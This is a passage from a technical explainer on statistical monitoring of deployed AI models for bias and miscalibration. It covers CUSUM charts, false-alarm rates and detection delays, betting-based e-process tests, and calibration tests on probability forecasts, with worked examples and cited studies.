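The weight is the signed error minus a slack, times a constant. For p = 0.77 and R = 0.5, it equals 0.69 × (p − y − 0.07). The slack of 0.07 is again about half of the shift, since the chart is set to detect a success rate 0.14 below the stated one.

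A CUSUM chart detects large biases faster than small ones. Lorden showed that a threshold of ln(370), or 5.9, on a sum of log-likelihood ratios guarantees an ARL0 of at least 370. For an agent like the ones described earlier, which predicted 77% success and achieved 22%, the sum grows by 0.33 per task on average, so the alarm comes after about 18 tasks. If the agent succeeds 63% of the time, the sum grows by only 0.05 per task, and detection takes roughly 100 tasks.

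Steiner and colleagues compared their likelihood weights with the simpler method of adding up observed minus expected deaths, which is a sum of signed errors without slack. They set both charts to an ARL0 of 9,600 patients, or about nine years of surgery. When the odds of death doubled, the chart with likelihood weights raised an alarm after 215 patients, and the simpler chart after 485.

In the study by Steiner and colleagues, only 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% for the whole centre, and a chart that ignored risk signalled that the trainees were unusually good. The risk-adjusted chart gave no such signal, because the trainees had been operating on easier cases. An experienced surgeon with difficult cases looked unusually bad until Steiner and colleagues adjusted for risk. In surgery, the chart tests the surgeon against probabilities from a separate risk model.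 When an AI model states the probabilities, the chart tests those probabilities, so an alarm means that outcomes no longer match the model's predictions.

This chart takes the stated probabilities as its baseline, so an agent with a known, accepted overconfidence would soon set it off. The operator should correct the probabilities first. Franck and colleagues do this with a formula that shifts and rescales the log-odds. For a neural network that classified photographs as vehicles or animals, the best correction shrank the log-odds to about a sixth, because the network's probabilities were far too close to 0 or 1. Their chart then monitors the corrected probabilities and needs only the predictions and the outcomes.

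It can also test for a change of scale, whereas R alone describes only a shift. If a model becomes overconfident at both ends, like Agent B earlier, the average odds can stay about right, and a chart of R could miss the change.

### Coarse ratings

Ratings from 1 to 5 produce whole-number errors, and the operator can again use log-likelihood ratios as the weights. Suppose that a model in control rates one level too low in 20% of cases, correctly in 60% and one level too high in 20%, and the operator wants to detect a change to 35%, 55% and 10%. The weight is ln(0.35/0.20) = +0.56 for a rating that is too low, ln(0.55/0.60) = −0.09 for a correct rating and ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 for one that is too high.

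The ordinary chart also works on whole-number errors, but Bourazas warns that only certain values of ARL0 are then possible. For example, if the slack is half a level, the sum moves in half-level steps, so thresholds of 4.6 and 4.9 levels give the same chart. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to raise the threshold to 5 and accept the resulting ARL0.

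## How quickly can a bias be caught for a given rate of false alarms?

The CUSUM chart in the running example finds a fall of 0.10 after 29 audited cases on average and gives a false alarm about every 370. An operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold h and accept a longer delay. A formula that the statistician David Siegmund published in 1985 gives the price. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it for its simplicity. For one of the chart's two sums, the formula is

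average run length = (e^(−2mb) + 2mb − 1) / (2m²)

Here b is h + 1.166, and m is the average amount by which each case moves the sum when it is away from zero. The 1.166 is there because the sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. In control, m is −k. After a shift of delta, it is delta − k. With the usual slack of k = delta/2, and writing x for delta × (h + 1.166), this becomes

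ARL0 = (2 / delta²) × (e^x − x − 1)

delay = (2 / delta²) × (e^(−x) + x − 1)

In the running example, k is 0.25 and h is 8, so x is 4.58, ARL0 is 738 and the delay is 28.7 cases. Numerically computed tables from the software company SAS give 736.78 and 28.76. Running both sums doubles the rate of false alarms, which brings ARL0 back to about 370. The formula is accurate enough to reveal a probable misprint in the SAS tables. For k = 0.25 and h = 6, SAS lists a one-sided ARL0 of 350.80, but the formula gives 251, and SAS's own two-sided figure implies 250.80.

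The same check applies to software defaults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* describes k = sigma/2 and h = 4 sigma as common settings, and the SAS tables list a two-sided ARL0 of 168 for them. At ten audits a day, that means a false alarm about every 17 days on average.

### Why small biases take so long to find

The next table gives the delay for one sum, with the slack matched to the shift. In the running example, an ARL0 of 1,000 audited cases means a false alarm every 100 days on average, and an ARL0 of 10,000 means one every 1,000 days.

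| Change in mean error | Delta | h for ARL0 1,000 | Delay | h for ARL0 10,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 5.1 | 10 cases (1 day) | 7.4 | 15 cases (1.5 days) |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 31 cases (3 days) | 13.1 | 49 cases (5 days) |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 13.1 | 83 cases (8 days) | 21.9 | 153 cases (15 days) |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 19.7 | 243 cases (24 days) | 38.9 | 605 cases (61 days) |

After a shift, each case adds delta²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio on average. This is 0.125 when delta is 0.5 and 0.005, or 25 times less, when delta is 0.1. The delay in the table grows by a factor of less than 25 because a chart tuned to a tiny shift moves slowly, so it has fewer separate chances to raise a false alarm in 1,000 cases, which lets it use a lower alarm threshold.

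Reducing false alarms adds much less delay when the bias is large. Making them ten times rarer adds about 5 cases to the delay at a delta of 1, 18 at 0.5 and 362 at 0.1. A better chart would not reduce these added delays much. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews a proof that, when ARL0 is large, no rule can have a worst-case delay that grows more slowly than ln(ARL0) divided by delta²/2. In the paper's simulation of a half-sigma shift, three other rules, including one that adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting date, were slower than the CUSUM chart in the worst case but faster when the change came later.

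In the running example, a small bias does more harm before it is caught than a large one. With an ARL0 of 1,000, a bias of 0.20 shifts the summed risk scores by 21 points before the alarm, a bias of 0.10 by 31, and a bias of 0.02 by 49. With an ARL0 of 10,000, the smallest bias shifts them by 121 points.

More audits per day shorten detection time almost proportionally. At 20 audits a day, keeping to one false alarm per 100 days requires an ARL0 of 2,000 cases, and the sum detects the fall of 0.10 in 36 cases, or 1.8 days instead of 3.1. A noisier reference slows detection, so with yes-or-no outcomes and a sigma of 0.5, a bias of 0.10 takes 11 days to detect at an ARL0 of 1,000.

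### What the average run length hides

While a model is in control, a CUSUM sum keeps returning to zero. Each return is a fresh start, with the same small chance of reaching the threshold before the next one, so the wait for a false alarm is like the wait for a rare number on a roulette wheel. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that the distribution of this wait approaches an exponential one as the threshold rises. The chance of a false alarm within n cases is then roughly

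1 − e^(−n / ARL0)

An unbiased model has a 63% chance of setting off the chart within ARL0 cases. With an ARL0 of 370 cases, or 37 days, half of all unbiased models would set it off within 26 days, and about one in ten would do so within the first four or five days. An early false alarm is therefore poor evidence that the threshold is wrong, and a first month without alarms doesn't show that it is right, since 44% of unbiased models would have one.

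An operator may care more about avoiding false alarms for a whole year than about the average number of cases between them. For a 90% chance of no false alarm in a year of 3,650 audited cases, ARL0 has to be about 35,000. The chart would then take about 65 cases, or six and a half days, to detect the fall of 0.10.

Detection delays vary too. For the chart with h = 8, the delay averages 29 cases with a standard deviation of about 17, so a delay of anywhere from one to five days is unremarkable. The free software in *Package ‘spc’* (Knoth, 2024) calculates quantiles of the run length as well as its average.

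### Running many charts at once

Operators usually run more than one chart. Suppose the expert gives each audited case five ratings, one for each type of risk, and the cases fall into four equally common groups. The operator could run five charts, one for each type of risk, or 20 charts to cover each combination of risk type and group. For simplicity, each chart here has a single sum, and the errors on different charts are independent.

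| Charts | Cases per chart per day | ARL0 of each chart | Days between false alarms | Days to find a fall of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 overall | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 3 |
| 5 rating types | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 3 |
| 5 rating types × 4 groups | 2.5 | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| The same 20 charts, higher threshold | 2.5 | 5,000 | 100 | 17 |

Adding rating types makes false alarms more frequent, but splitting cases by group does not, because each case still updates only five charts. After the split, each chart receives cases at a quarter of the rate. The higher threshold in the last row brings false alarms back to one per 100 days, but detecting a bias then takes 13 more cases per chart.

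The best choice of charts depends on where the operator expects bias. If a new model version lowers every score by 0.10, the charts that pool all groups detect the change in 3 days. If only one group's scores fall, the pooled mean moves by 0.025, and a pooled chart tuned to detect a shift of 0.10 takes about 26 days, compared with 12 days for the group's own chart. Running both kinds is reasonable, but it doubles the number of updates and therefore the false alarms, unless the operator raises the thresholds.

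A monitor can also pool evidence across charts. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple rule that adds the CUSUM statistics of all the streams and raises one alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The rule works even if the change reaches different streams at different times. However, it does not identify which streams have changed, and doing so generally takes more evidence.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that a long ARL0 cannot make the list of flagged charts trustworthy. If no stream has changed, a set of charts with a finite ARL0 will still eventually raise an alarm, and every entry on the list will then be false, however long the wait was. They propose limiting the error divided by the expected monitoring time. For example, to hold the expected share of false entries to 10% over a monitoring period that averages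 1,000 steps, the operator would set this limit at 0.0001. One of their procedures lowers the threshold for flagging the remaining charts when several charts show strong evidence of a change. In simulations with changes at fixed times, it reported sooner than a time-adjusted CUSUM procedure and found more of the true changes.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures depend on much the same assumptions as the proofs that the CUSUM chart is optimal, and any of these assumptions can fail without the chart showing it.

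**Correlated cases.** If successive errors resemble each other, chance runs in one direction last longer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) allows for this by replacing sigma squared with the long-run variance, which also includes the covariances between each error and all the others. If the correlation is 0.2 between neighbouring errors and fades geometrically with distance, the long-run variance is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, times sigma squared. With this variance, Siegmund's formula gives the running example an ARL0 of roughly 115 instead of 370. Raising the threshold to bring the ARL0 back to 370 lengthens the delay from 29 cases to about 39.

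Correlation can also slow detection on other charts. In one setting from *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021), which studies a chart for the ratio of two measurements, the delay rose from 19.1 samples without correlation to 59.7 with strong correlation. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) found no closed formula for the run length of a CUSUM chart built on a model of the correlation, and used simulation instead.

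**A baseline from few cases.** An error in the baseline acts like a small permanent bias. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that the effect on ARL0 was still substantial with 1,000 baseline cases. For the running example, with sigma known exactly, Siegmund's formula gives these results:

| Baseline cases | Days of audits | Median ARL0 | One baseline in ten gives an ARL0 below |
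|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 246 | 93 |
| 200 | 20 | 328 | 212 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 360 | 322 |

Averaging ARL0 over possible baseline estimates hides the effect of an unlucky one. For a single sum with a nominal ARL0 of 738 and a baseline estimated from 50 cases, ARL0 falls to 184 if the estimate is one standard error off in the unlucky direction, and rises to about 4,200 if it is off by the same amount in the other direction. The average of the two is about 2,200, well above the nominal figure, but an operator with the unlucky estimate gets four times as many false alarms as intended. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes the same effect, in which early false alarms can become more likely even where the average run length increases.

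Gandy and Kvaløy therefore set the threshold by resampling. The operator draws many artificial baselines from the real one, with replacement, and calculates how much error each would cause in the threshold. Raising the threshold by a suitable margin then gives, say, a 90% chance that ARL0 is at least as long as intended. They found that this delayed detection only modestly. For a chart used in short production runs, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples, each with several measurements, when the false-alarm target is firm.

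Monitoring can also work without a baseline, by comparing later cases with earlier ones. Gordon and Pollak (1997), in *Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes*, showed that for high thresholds the ARL0 of such rules is about the same as if the starting mean were known. These rules cannot detect a bias that was present from the first case.

An error in sigma affects the false-alarm rate much more than the detection delay. If the operator sets up the chart with a sigma of 0.20 and the true value is 0.22, ARL0 drops from 370 to about 200. If the true value is 0.18, it rises to about 840. The delay stays between 28 and 30 cases, so an operator who tests the chart only with artificial shifts would not notice the error. Errors of this size are common, since an estimate of sigma from 50 cases has a standard error of about 10%.

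If the bias ramps up by 0.005 a day, the lower sum does not tend to rise until day 10, when the bias reaches the slack of 0.05. Chance fluctuations usually carry the sum over the threshold before the ramp ends. By a rough calculation, the alarm comes after about 12 days, compared with 3 for the step. By then the bias is about 0.06 and the summed scores are off by roughly 39 points, compared with 29 for the step. Knoth's software can calculate average run lengths under a steady drift, so an operator who is mainly concerned about ramps can use it to compare settings.

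### Tests on machine-learning monitors

The trade-off looks less clear-cut in practice. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a one-sided CUSUM chart on simulated medical risk models in 48 runs, covering 16 diseases in each of three simulated patient populations. The chart monitored a fairness gap, the difference in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those on Medicaid or without insurance. The results therefore concern a shift in a gap rather than in a mean signed error. In each run, the researchers estimated the chart's baseline from eight windows of 1,200 patients and widened the gap at window 20. They set the threshold at a multiple of the baseline's standard deviation, with a minimum of 0.15.

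| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 41 of 48 | 1.46 windows | 59 | 11 of 48 |
| 6 sigma | 40 of 48 | 2.50 windows | 27 | 5 of 48 |
| 8 sigma | 38 of 48 | 2.87 windows | 11 | 3 of 48 |

Doubling the threshold cut false alarms by four fifths, but the chart detected three fewer shifts. The average delay rose from about 1,800 patients to 3,400, which understates how much detection worsened because the average leaves out the shifts that the chart missed.

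Roy and colleagues report an ARL0 of 10 windows at 4 sigma and 52 at 8 sigma. They divided the total number of monitored in-control windows by the number of false alarms, many of which were repeats within the same run. Their figures are therefore not comparable with the ARL0 values above, which measure the wait for a first alarm. The number of runs with a false alarm is the safer guide.

At 6 sigma, all 27 false alarms came from one simulated population, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. That second population had the noisiest baseline and therefore the highest threshold. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population does not transfer to another, and they do not recommend a default.

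The short baseline probably explains much of this. An average of eight independent windows has a standard error of about 0.35 sigma, while the slack was only about 0.1 sigma. A baseline that was too low by that much would have made the sum climb steadily even if nothing was wrong.

Monitors use such charts because repeating an ordinary test at every step produces too many false alarms. In 2023 Heinrichs simulated models with a constant accuracy of 90% and noisy measurements. A t-test repeated at every step, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, gave a false alarm in about 80% of the histories, while two CUSUM schemes did so in fewer than 5%. These schemes limit the chance of any false alarm over the monitoring period, whereas Page's chart fixes the average time until one.

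Heinrichs also argued that an operator should specify how much deviation is tolerable, since with enough data a monitor will detect even a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%. The two CUSUM schemes could not include such a tolerance. Tuning the slack in Page's chart to the smallest bias worth fixing serves a similar purpose, though a smaller bias will still trigger an alarm if it lasts long enough.

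### Choosing a threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on what a false alarm costs and what a day of undetected bias costs. Write F for the cost of one investigation, D for the cost of a day of undetected bias, r for the number of biases expected per day and a for the number of audits per day. If A is the number of days between false alarms, the best A follows in three steps:

1. False alarms cost F / A per day on average.
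2. Undetected bias costs r × D × delay per day. By Siegmund's formula, the delay in days grows by about 2 / (a × delta²) each time ln A grows by 1.
3. The sum of the two costs is smallest when A = F × a × delta² / (2 × r × D).

Suppose an investigation costs $1,000, each day with a bias of 0.10 also costs $1,000, and the operator expects such a bias once every 200 days. With ten audits a day and a delta of 0.5, the best A is 250 days, which needs a threshold of about 11.7. The next table compares this choice with others, using both sums.

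| Days between false alarms | Delay in days | False alarms, per year | Undetected bias, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (h = 8) | 2.9 | $9,900 | $5,250 | $15,150 |
| 100 | 3.6 | $3,650 | $6,640 | $10,290 |
| 250 | 4.4 | $1,460 | $7,960 | $9,420 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | $370 | $9,970 | $10,340 |

The h = 8 chart used so far gives false alarms too often for these costs. Only about one in six of its alarms would be real, compared with more than half at 250 days.

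By the same calculation, doubling the audits to 20 a day and readjusting the threshold would save about $3,700 a year but require 3,650 more audits, so it is worthwhile only if an audit costs less than about a dollar. If under-rating a risk is more harmful than over-rating it, the operator can apply the formula to each sum separately and give the lower sum a lower threshold.

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use a fuller model from 1986 that also counts the cost of sampling, the time needed to find and repair a fault, and whether production continues meanwhile. They minimise expected cost and detection delay together, and require a minimum ARL0 to rule out charts that are cheap but constantly raise false alarms. Halme and Koivunen describe a different approach, developed by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, in which the operator states in advance how likely a change is at each case, updates the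 probability that it has already happened, and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough. They also describe a variant for harm that compounds over time, which adds a small constant to the CUSUM sum at every case.

The hardest number to supply is r, because published studies have not measured how often deployed models drift. The total cost is not very sensitive to it, though. In the example, an operator who believed that biases arise a quarter as often as they really do would choose 1,000 days instead of 250, which would make the total cost about 10% higher than necessary.

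## What changes if the monitor is checked after every case?

The operator sets a CUSUM chart's threshold with a check after every case in mind, but an ordinary significance test repeated that often raises too many false alarms. Suppose the operator in the running example averages all the signed errors so far after each audit, and raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the model is unbiased, a single check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With bell-curve errors and a check after every case, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19% within 10 cases, 37% within 100 and 53% within 1,000, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

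The average over the first 100 cases barely affects the average over 10,000, because those 100 cases make up only 1% of the larger set. The average over a million cases is nearly unrelated to both. An operator who never stops checking therefore gets unlimited, almost independent 5% chances of a false alarm. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) reaches the same conclusion from the law of the iterated logarithm, which says that the average after n cases, measured in standard errors, repeatedly returns to about √(2 ln ln n). That expression grows without limit, but it is only 2.3 after a million cases. The paper quotes the statistician I. J. Good's view that such slow growth makes the objection "theoretical rather than practical".

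Simulations suggest that Good was too relaxed about this. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), checking 200 fair coin tosses five times, with a 5% test each time, produced false rejections 16.5% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on website experiments, found more than twice the nominal error rate at 10,000 observations for every stopping policy it simulated. *Who Drifted* (2026) found the same problem in a rolling test on scores from language-model judges. The obvious fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the planned checks. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which ran drift tests daily for 30 days on data without drift, the correction removed many false alarms but made the tests less sensitive. The correction also requires an end date, which a deployed model seldom has.

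### A test built from bets

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid the problem by treating the test as a game. Signed errors on a scale from 0 to 1 always lie between −1 and 1, which is all the game needs to know about them:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next case, choose a stake λ between −1 and 1. It may depend on earlier cases but not on this one.
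3. After the audit, multiply the wealth by 1 − λ × signed error.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%.

The sign of the stake sets the direction of the test. With λ = 1, an error of −0.25 multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and an error of +0.25 multiplies it by 0.75, so a positive stake makes money when judgments are too low. A negative stake makes money when they are too high. Here are both bets on the ten cases used earlier, just after the mean error has fallen to −0.10:

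| Case | Signed error | Wealth, λ = 1 (betting on "too low") | Wealth, λ = −1 (betting on "too high") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | +0.10 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.30 | 1.68 | 0.49 |
| 5 | +0.05 | 1.60 | 0.52 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 1.92 | 0.41 |
| 7 | −0.05 | 2.01 | 0.39 |
| 8 | −0.40 | 2.82 | 0.24 |
| 9 | +0.15 | 2.40 | 0.27 |
| 10 | +0.05 | 2.28 | 0.28 |

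If the mean error is zero, the average multiplier is 1 − λ × 0 = 1 for any stake the operator fixed before seeing the case. Expected wealth therefore stays at 1 whatever stakes the operator chooses in this way. If the judgments are too high, a positive stake reduces wealth on average, so an alarm from it is evidence specifically that they are too low. A process that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the operator chooses to stop is called an e-process.

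Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the operator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and let p be the chance that this ever happens with an unbiased model. The histories in which it happens contribute at least 20p to the expected wealth, and the others contribute at least zero. Since the expected wealth is at most 1, p is at most 1/20. This limit covers all future checks together, so the operator doesn't need to decide in advance how many to make.

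The game doesn't require normally distributed errors or a known sigma, but the expected value of each error must be zero *given all the earlier ones*, which is another reason to pick audits at random.

To test both directions, the operator can give each bet half of the starting wealth and raise an alarm when their combined wealth reaches 20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) stresses that every audited case has to count, including the inconvenient ones. A bet cannot recover once its wealth reaches zero, which a single error of +1 would cause at λ = 1. The textbook therefore suggests holding back part of the wealth from each bet. Holding back half is equivalent to halving the stake.

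The operator still needs an exact baseline. If the accepted mean is −0.03 but the operator bets against zero, the wealth reaches 20 after about 330 cases on average, even if the bias hasn't changed. The operator can allow for that bias by adding 0.03 to each error, which means betting against a mean of −0.03, but this raises the average time to detect a mean of −0.10 from 40 cases to about 63.

### What a clean history costs

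The figure of 40 cases comes from the logarithm of the wealth. With λ = 1, each case adds ln(1 − error) to it, which averages 0.078 when the mean error is −0.10 and sigma is 0.20. The wealth reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches ln 20 = 3.0, and 3.0 / 0.078 is 38.5 cases. The last bet usually takes the wealth a little past 20, which brings the average to 40. A formula in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives an upper bound of 46 for this average, so the estimate is about right.

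If the operator trusted that the errors follow a bell curve and knew sigma, the likelihood ratio behind the CUSUM chart would also be a fair multiplier, and a better one. Its logarithm would grow by 0.125 per case on average, and the ratio would reach 20 after about 27 cases. The multiplier that doesn't assume a shape for the errors needs about 13 more.

A bias takes longer to find if it begins after a run of clean cases. While the mean error is zero, *expected* wealth stays at 1, but it is an average over a few histories with high wealth and many with low wealth. A loss of 20% followed by a gain of 20% leaves 0.96, and the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.021 per case on average. After 200 clean cases it has fallen by 4.3, so the typical wealth is about 0.014. Once the bias begins, recovering that loss takes 4.3 / 0.078 = 55 cases. A bias that would have taken four days to find at launch therefore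 takes nine and a half. After a clean year it would take more than three months.

The operator can lose less by placing smaller bets. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe several rules that set each stake from the errors so far. A simple one divides the average error by the variance of the errors, reverses the sign and keeps the result between 0 and 1. For an unbiased model, the average soon settles near zero, and so does the stake. By a rough calculation, the operator then loses about half of the wealth over 200 clean cases, instead of nearly all of it.

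Detection still takes about 90 cases when the stake depends on the running average of past errors. That average contains 200 clean errors and barely moves when the biased ones arrive, so the rule keeps its money but bets little of it. The benefit appears after a longer clean period. After 1,000 clean cases, detection takes roughly 200 cases, compared with 315 for a fixed stake of 1.

### Restarting the bets

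Shin and colleagues deal with lost wealth by opening a new bet at every case. The sum of all the bets is an *e-detector*, and updating it takes one line:

new total = (1 − λ × signed error) × (previous total + 1)

The added 1 is new money for the latest bet. After n cases the operator has paid in n units, and since every bet is fair, the expected total for an unbiased model is at most n. If the alarm comes when the total reaches 1,000, the operator must have paid in at least 1,000 units on average by then, so the ARL0 is at least 1,000 cases. By the same argument, the chance of a false alarm within n cases is at most n divided by the threshold.

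Replacing "previous total + 1" with the larger of the previous total and 1 gives a version of Page's CUSUM chart, which follows only the best bet. The guaranteed ARL0 is then far too cautious. The CUSUM chart with h = 8 raises an alarm when its likelihood ratio reaches about 55, which guarantees an ARL0 of only 55 for one sum, while the true value is 738. Finding the true value requires knowing how errors behave in control. When this is unknown, Shin and colleagues recommend adding 1 instead, which never raises an alarm later than CUSUM at the same threshold.

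They tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, treating an average points difference of −1 or worse as normal. They assumed only that no game would end more than 80 points apart, and set the alarm threshold at 1,000. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

Restarting is also compatible with a lifetime limit on false alarms, provided that the starting amounts add up to no more than 1. For example, the bets can start with 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Later bets then have less money and need stronger evidence. The next table gives rough average delays, in audited cases, for a fall of 0.10 in the running example, with λ = 1 throughout:

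| Clean cases before the fall | One bet, 5% lifetime limit | New bets with shrinking amounts, 5% lifetime limit | New bets of 1, at most 5% in the first year | New bets of 1, ARL0 of at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 110 | 55 |
| 200 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 315 | 155 | 85 | 30 |
| 3,650 (one year) | 1,040 | 190 | 85 | 30 |

With equal starting amounts, the delay no longer depends on how long the model has behaved well. At an ARL0 of 1,000, the delay is close to the 31 cases for a CUSUM chart, which requires a known sigma.

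### A lifetime limit or a long average wait?

A limit of 5% on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is a much stronger guarantee than an ARL0 of 1,000 cases, which allows a false alarm every 100 days on average. This makes an alarm easy to defend. A customer who wants to reject a supplier's model, or an operator about to withdraw one that many people depend on, can say that an unbiased model had at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring had lasted and whoever decided when to look.

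Under a lifetime limit, a monitor takes longer to detect a change the longer it has been running. Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so there is no worst-case delay. In the table, the delay of 190 cases after one clean year would rise to about 250 after ten. The limit also covers only one alarm, so after a repair the operator has to start another test with its own 5% limit.

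For a monitor meant to run for years, guaranteeing a long average wait before a false alarm (an ARL guarantee) is the better choice, because operators replace models and edit prompts, and a bias in the fourth year does as much harm as one in the first. An operator who finds a false alarm every 100 days too many can raise the threshold to 73,000. This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in the first year of 3,650 audits and delays detection by about 55 more cases. Over ten years the chance would still be around 40%, which most organisations could accept because a false alarm usually leads only to an investigation. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a study of models that adapt themselves while in use, warns that an ARL guarantee covers the wait for the first false alarm and does not limit how many follow after restarts.

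Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, ran monitors with both kinds of guarantee on models that predict early mortgage repayment, using 20,000 loans a month. When interest rates fall, many borrowers repay early, which raises the overall level of early repayment without necessarily changing which loans are most likely to be repaid early. Xu therefore monitored this level separately from the calibration slope, which measures how strongly the log-odds of early repayment rise with the model's predicted log-odds.

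One slope monitor had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Another, restarted every month, had a mean time to false alarm of at least 20 months. On data from 2016 to August 2025, the first raised no alarm for either a model retrained every year or one frozen in 2015. The restarted monitor signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018 and a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019. These results are not directly comparable, because the first monitor tested only for a slope below a tolerated limit and the second tested for any change.

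The restarted monitor also raised far fewer false alarms than its guarantee allows. When Xu simulated outcomes with a constant slope over the same 116 months, the monitor raised a false alarm in only 2% to 4% of histories. The 20 months are a guaranteed minimum, so an operator who treated them as a forecast would expect far too many false alarms.

Of the three monitors, Xu's level monitor comes closest to testing for directional bias. It allowed a shift of 0.10 in the log-odds in either direction, and it first crossed its threshold in January 2018 for both models.

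### Calibration tests for stated probabilities

The same betting game works when a model states probabilities and the outcomes are yes or no. For the agent that predicts 77% success, a bet on overconfidence with λ = −1 multiplies the wealth by 1.77 after a failure and by 0.77 after a success. If the agent succeeds 77% of the time, as predicted, the average multiplier is 1. The wealth reaches 20 after about eight tasks if the agent succeeds 22% of the time, and after about 70 if it succeeds 63% of the time.

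Some models forecast a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, by giving a probability for every range of values. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) test these forecasts using the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They shift towards 0 if the forecasts are too high and towards 1 if they are too low. The test fits a curve to the distribution of past PIT values and multiplies the wealth by the height of the curve at the next PIT value. The area under the curve is 1, so the average multiplier is 1 if PIT values are evenly spread.

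Arnold and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of 360 forecasts each for every combination of bias and wrong spread. They compared the bets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of a distribution's shape that allows the data to be checked only once. The standard test detected bias more often, but the bets were better at detecting a wrong spread. An operator who mainly wants to detect directional bias therefore gives up some power to be able to check at any time. The bets were competitive only because betting could stop at peak wealth. Judged by final wealth alone, they did worse than the standard tests.

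Weather forecasts show why the peak matters. Arnold and colleagues tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to early 2014, using the first year to fit the starting curve. For day-ahead wind speeds at Schwerin, a histogram of all the PIT values looked almost flat and the final wealth was close to zero, so neither showed a problem. But the wealth had passed 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other direction afterwards. The two biases cancelled out in the histogram, and bets fitted to the first bias lost money on the second. The rejection in 2011 remains valid despite that loss. On the island of Helgoland, the wealth for temperature forecasts grew in the first half of each year but not in the second, which revealed a seasonal bias. A monitor that displays only current wealth would hide a reversal like Schwerin's,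 so an operator should keep the full wealth history.

A PIT test responds to wrong spread as well as to bias, and the operator has to look at the histogram to tell them apart. A slope means bias, and a U shape means the forecasts were too narrow. For forecasts of many quantities at once, such as wind across a map, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger's *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) recommends separate checks of simple summaries. Checking the average across the map shows directly whether the forecasts run high or low.

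These tests check whether a forecaster is calibrated, so they also respond to an old bias that the operator has accepted. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tests only for change. Its method, PITMonitor, ranks each PIT value among all the earlier ones and bets that the ranks will stop being evenly spread. It needs no baseline period, and it uses the shrinking amounts described above to limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%.

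Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The table shows it beside two common drift detectors with their default settings:

| | False alarms before the change | Average delay, sudden change | Average delay, gradual change | Average delay, change spreading from a small region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
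| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

Page-Hinkley's short delays come from the 0.4% of streams in which it had not already raised a false alarm, and they reflect its default settings more than the method itself. ADWIN, which compares the averages of an older and a newer stretch of data, beat PITMonitor on every measure here, but its false-alarm rate was observed on only 2,500 cases and is not guaranteed over a longer run. PITMonitor may miss a lasting shift that follows a long clean history. New cases join the ranking, so the shift gradually comes to look normal, and the wealth may grow too slowly to reach the threshold before that happens. An alarm also does not show whether calibration has become worse or better.

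### Language models

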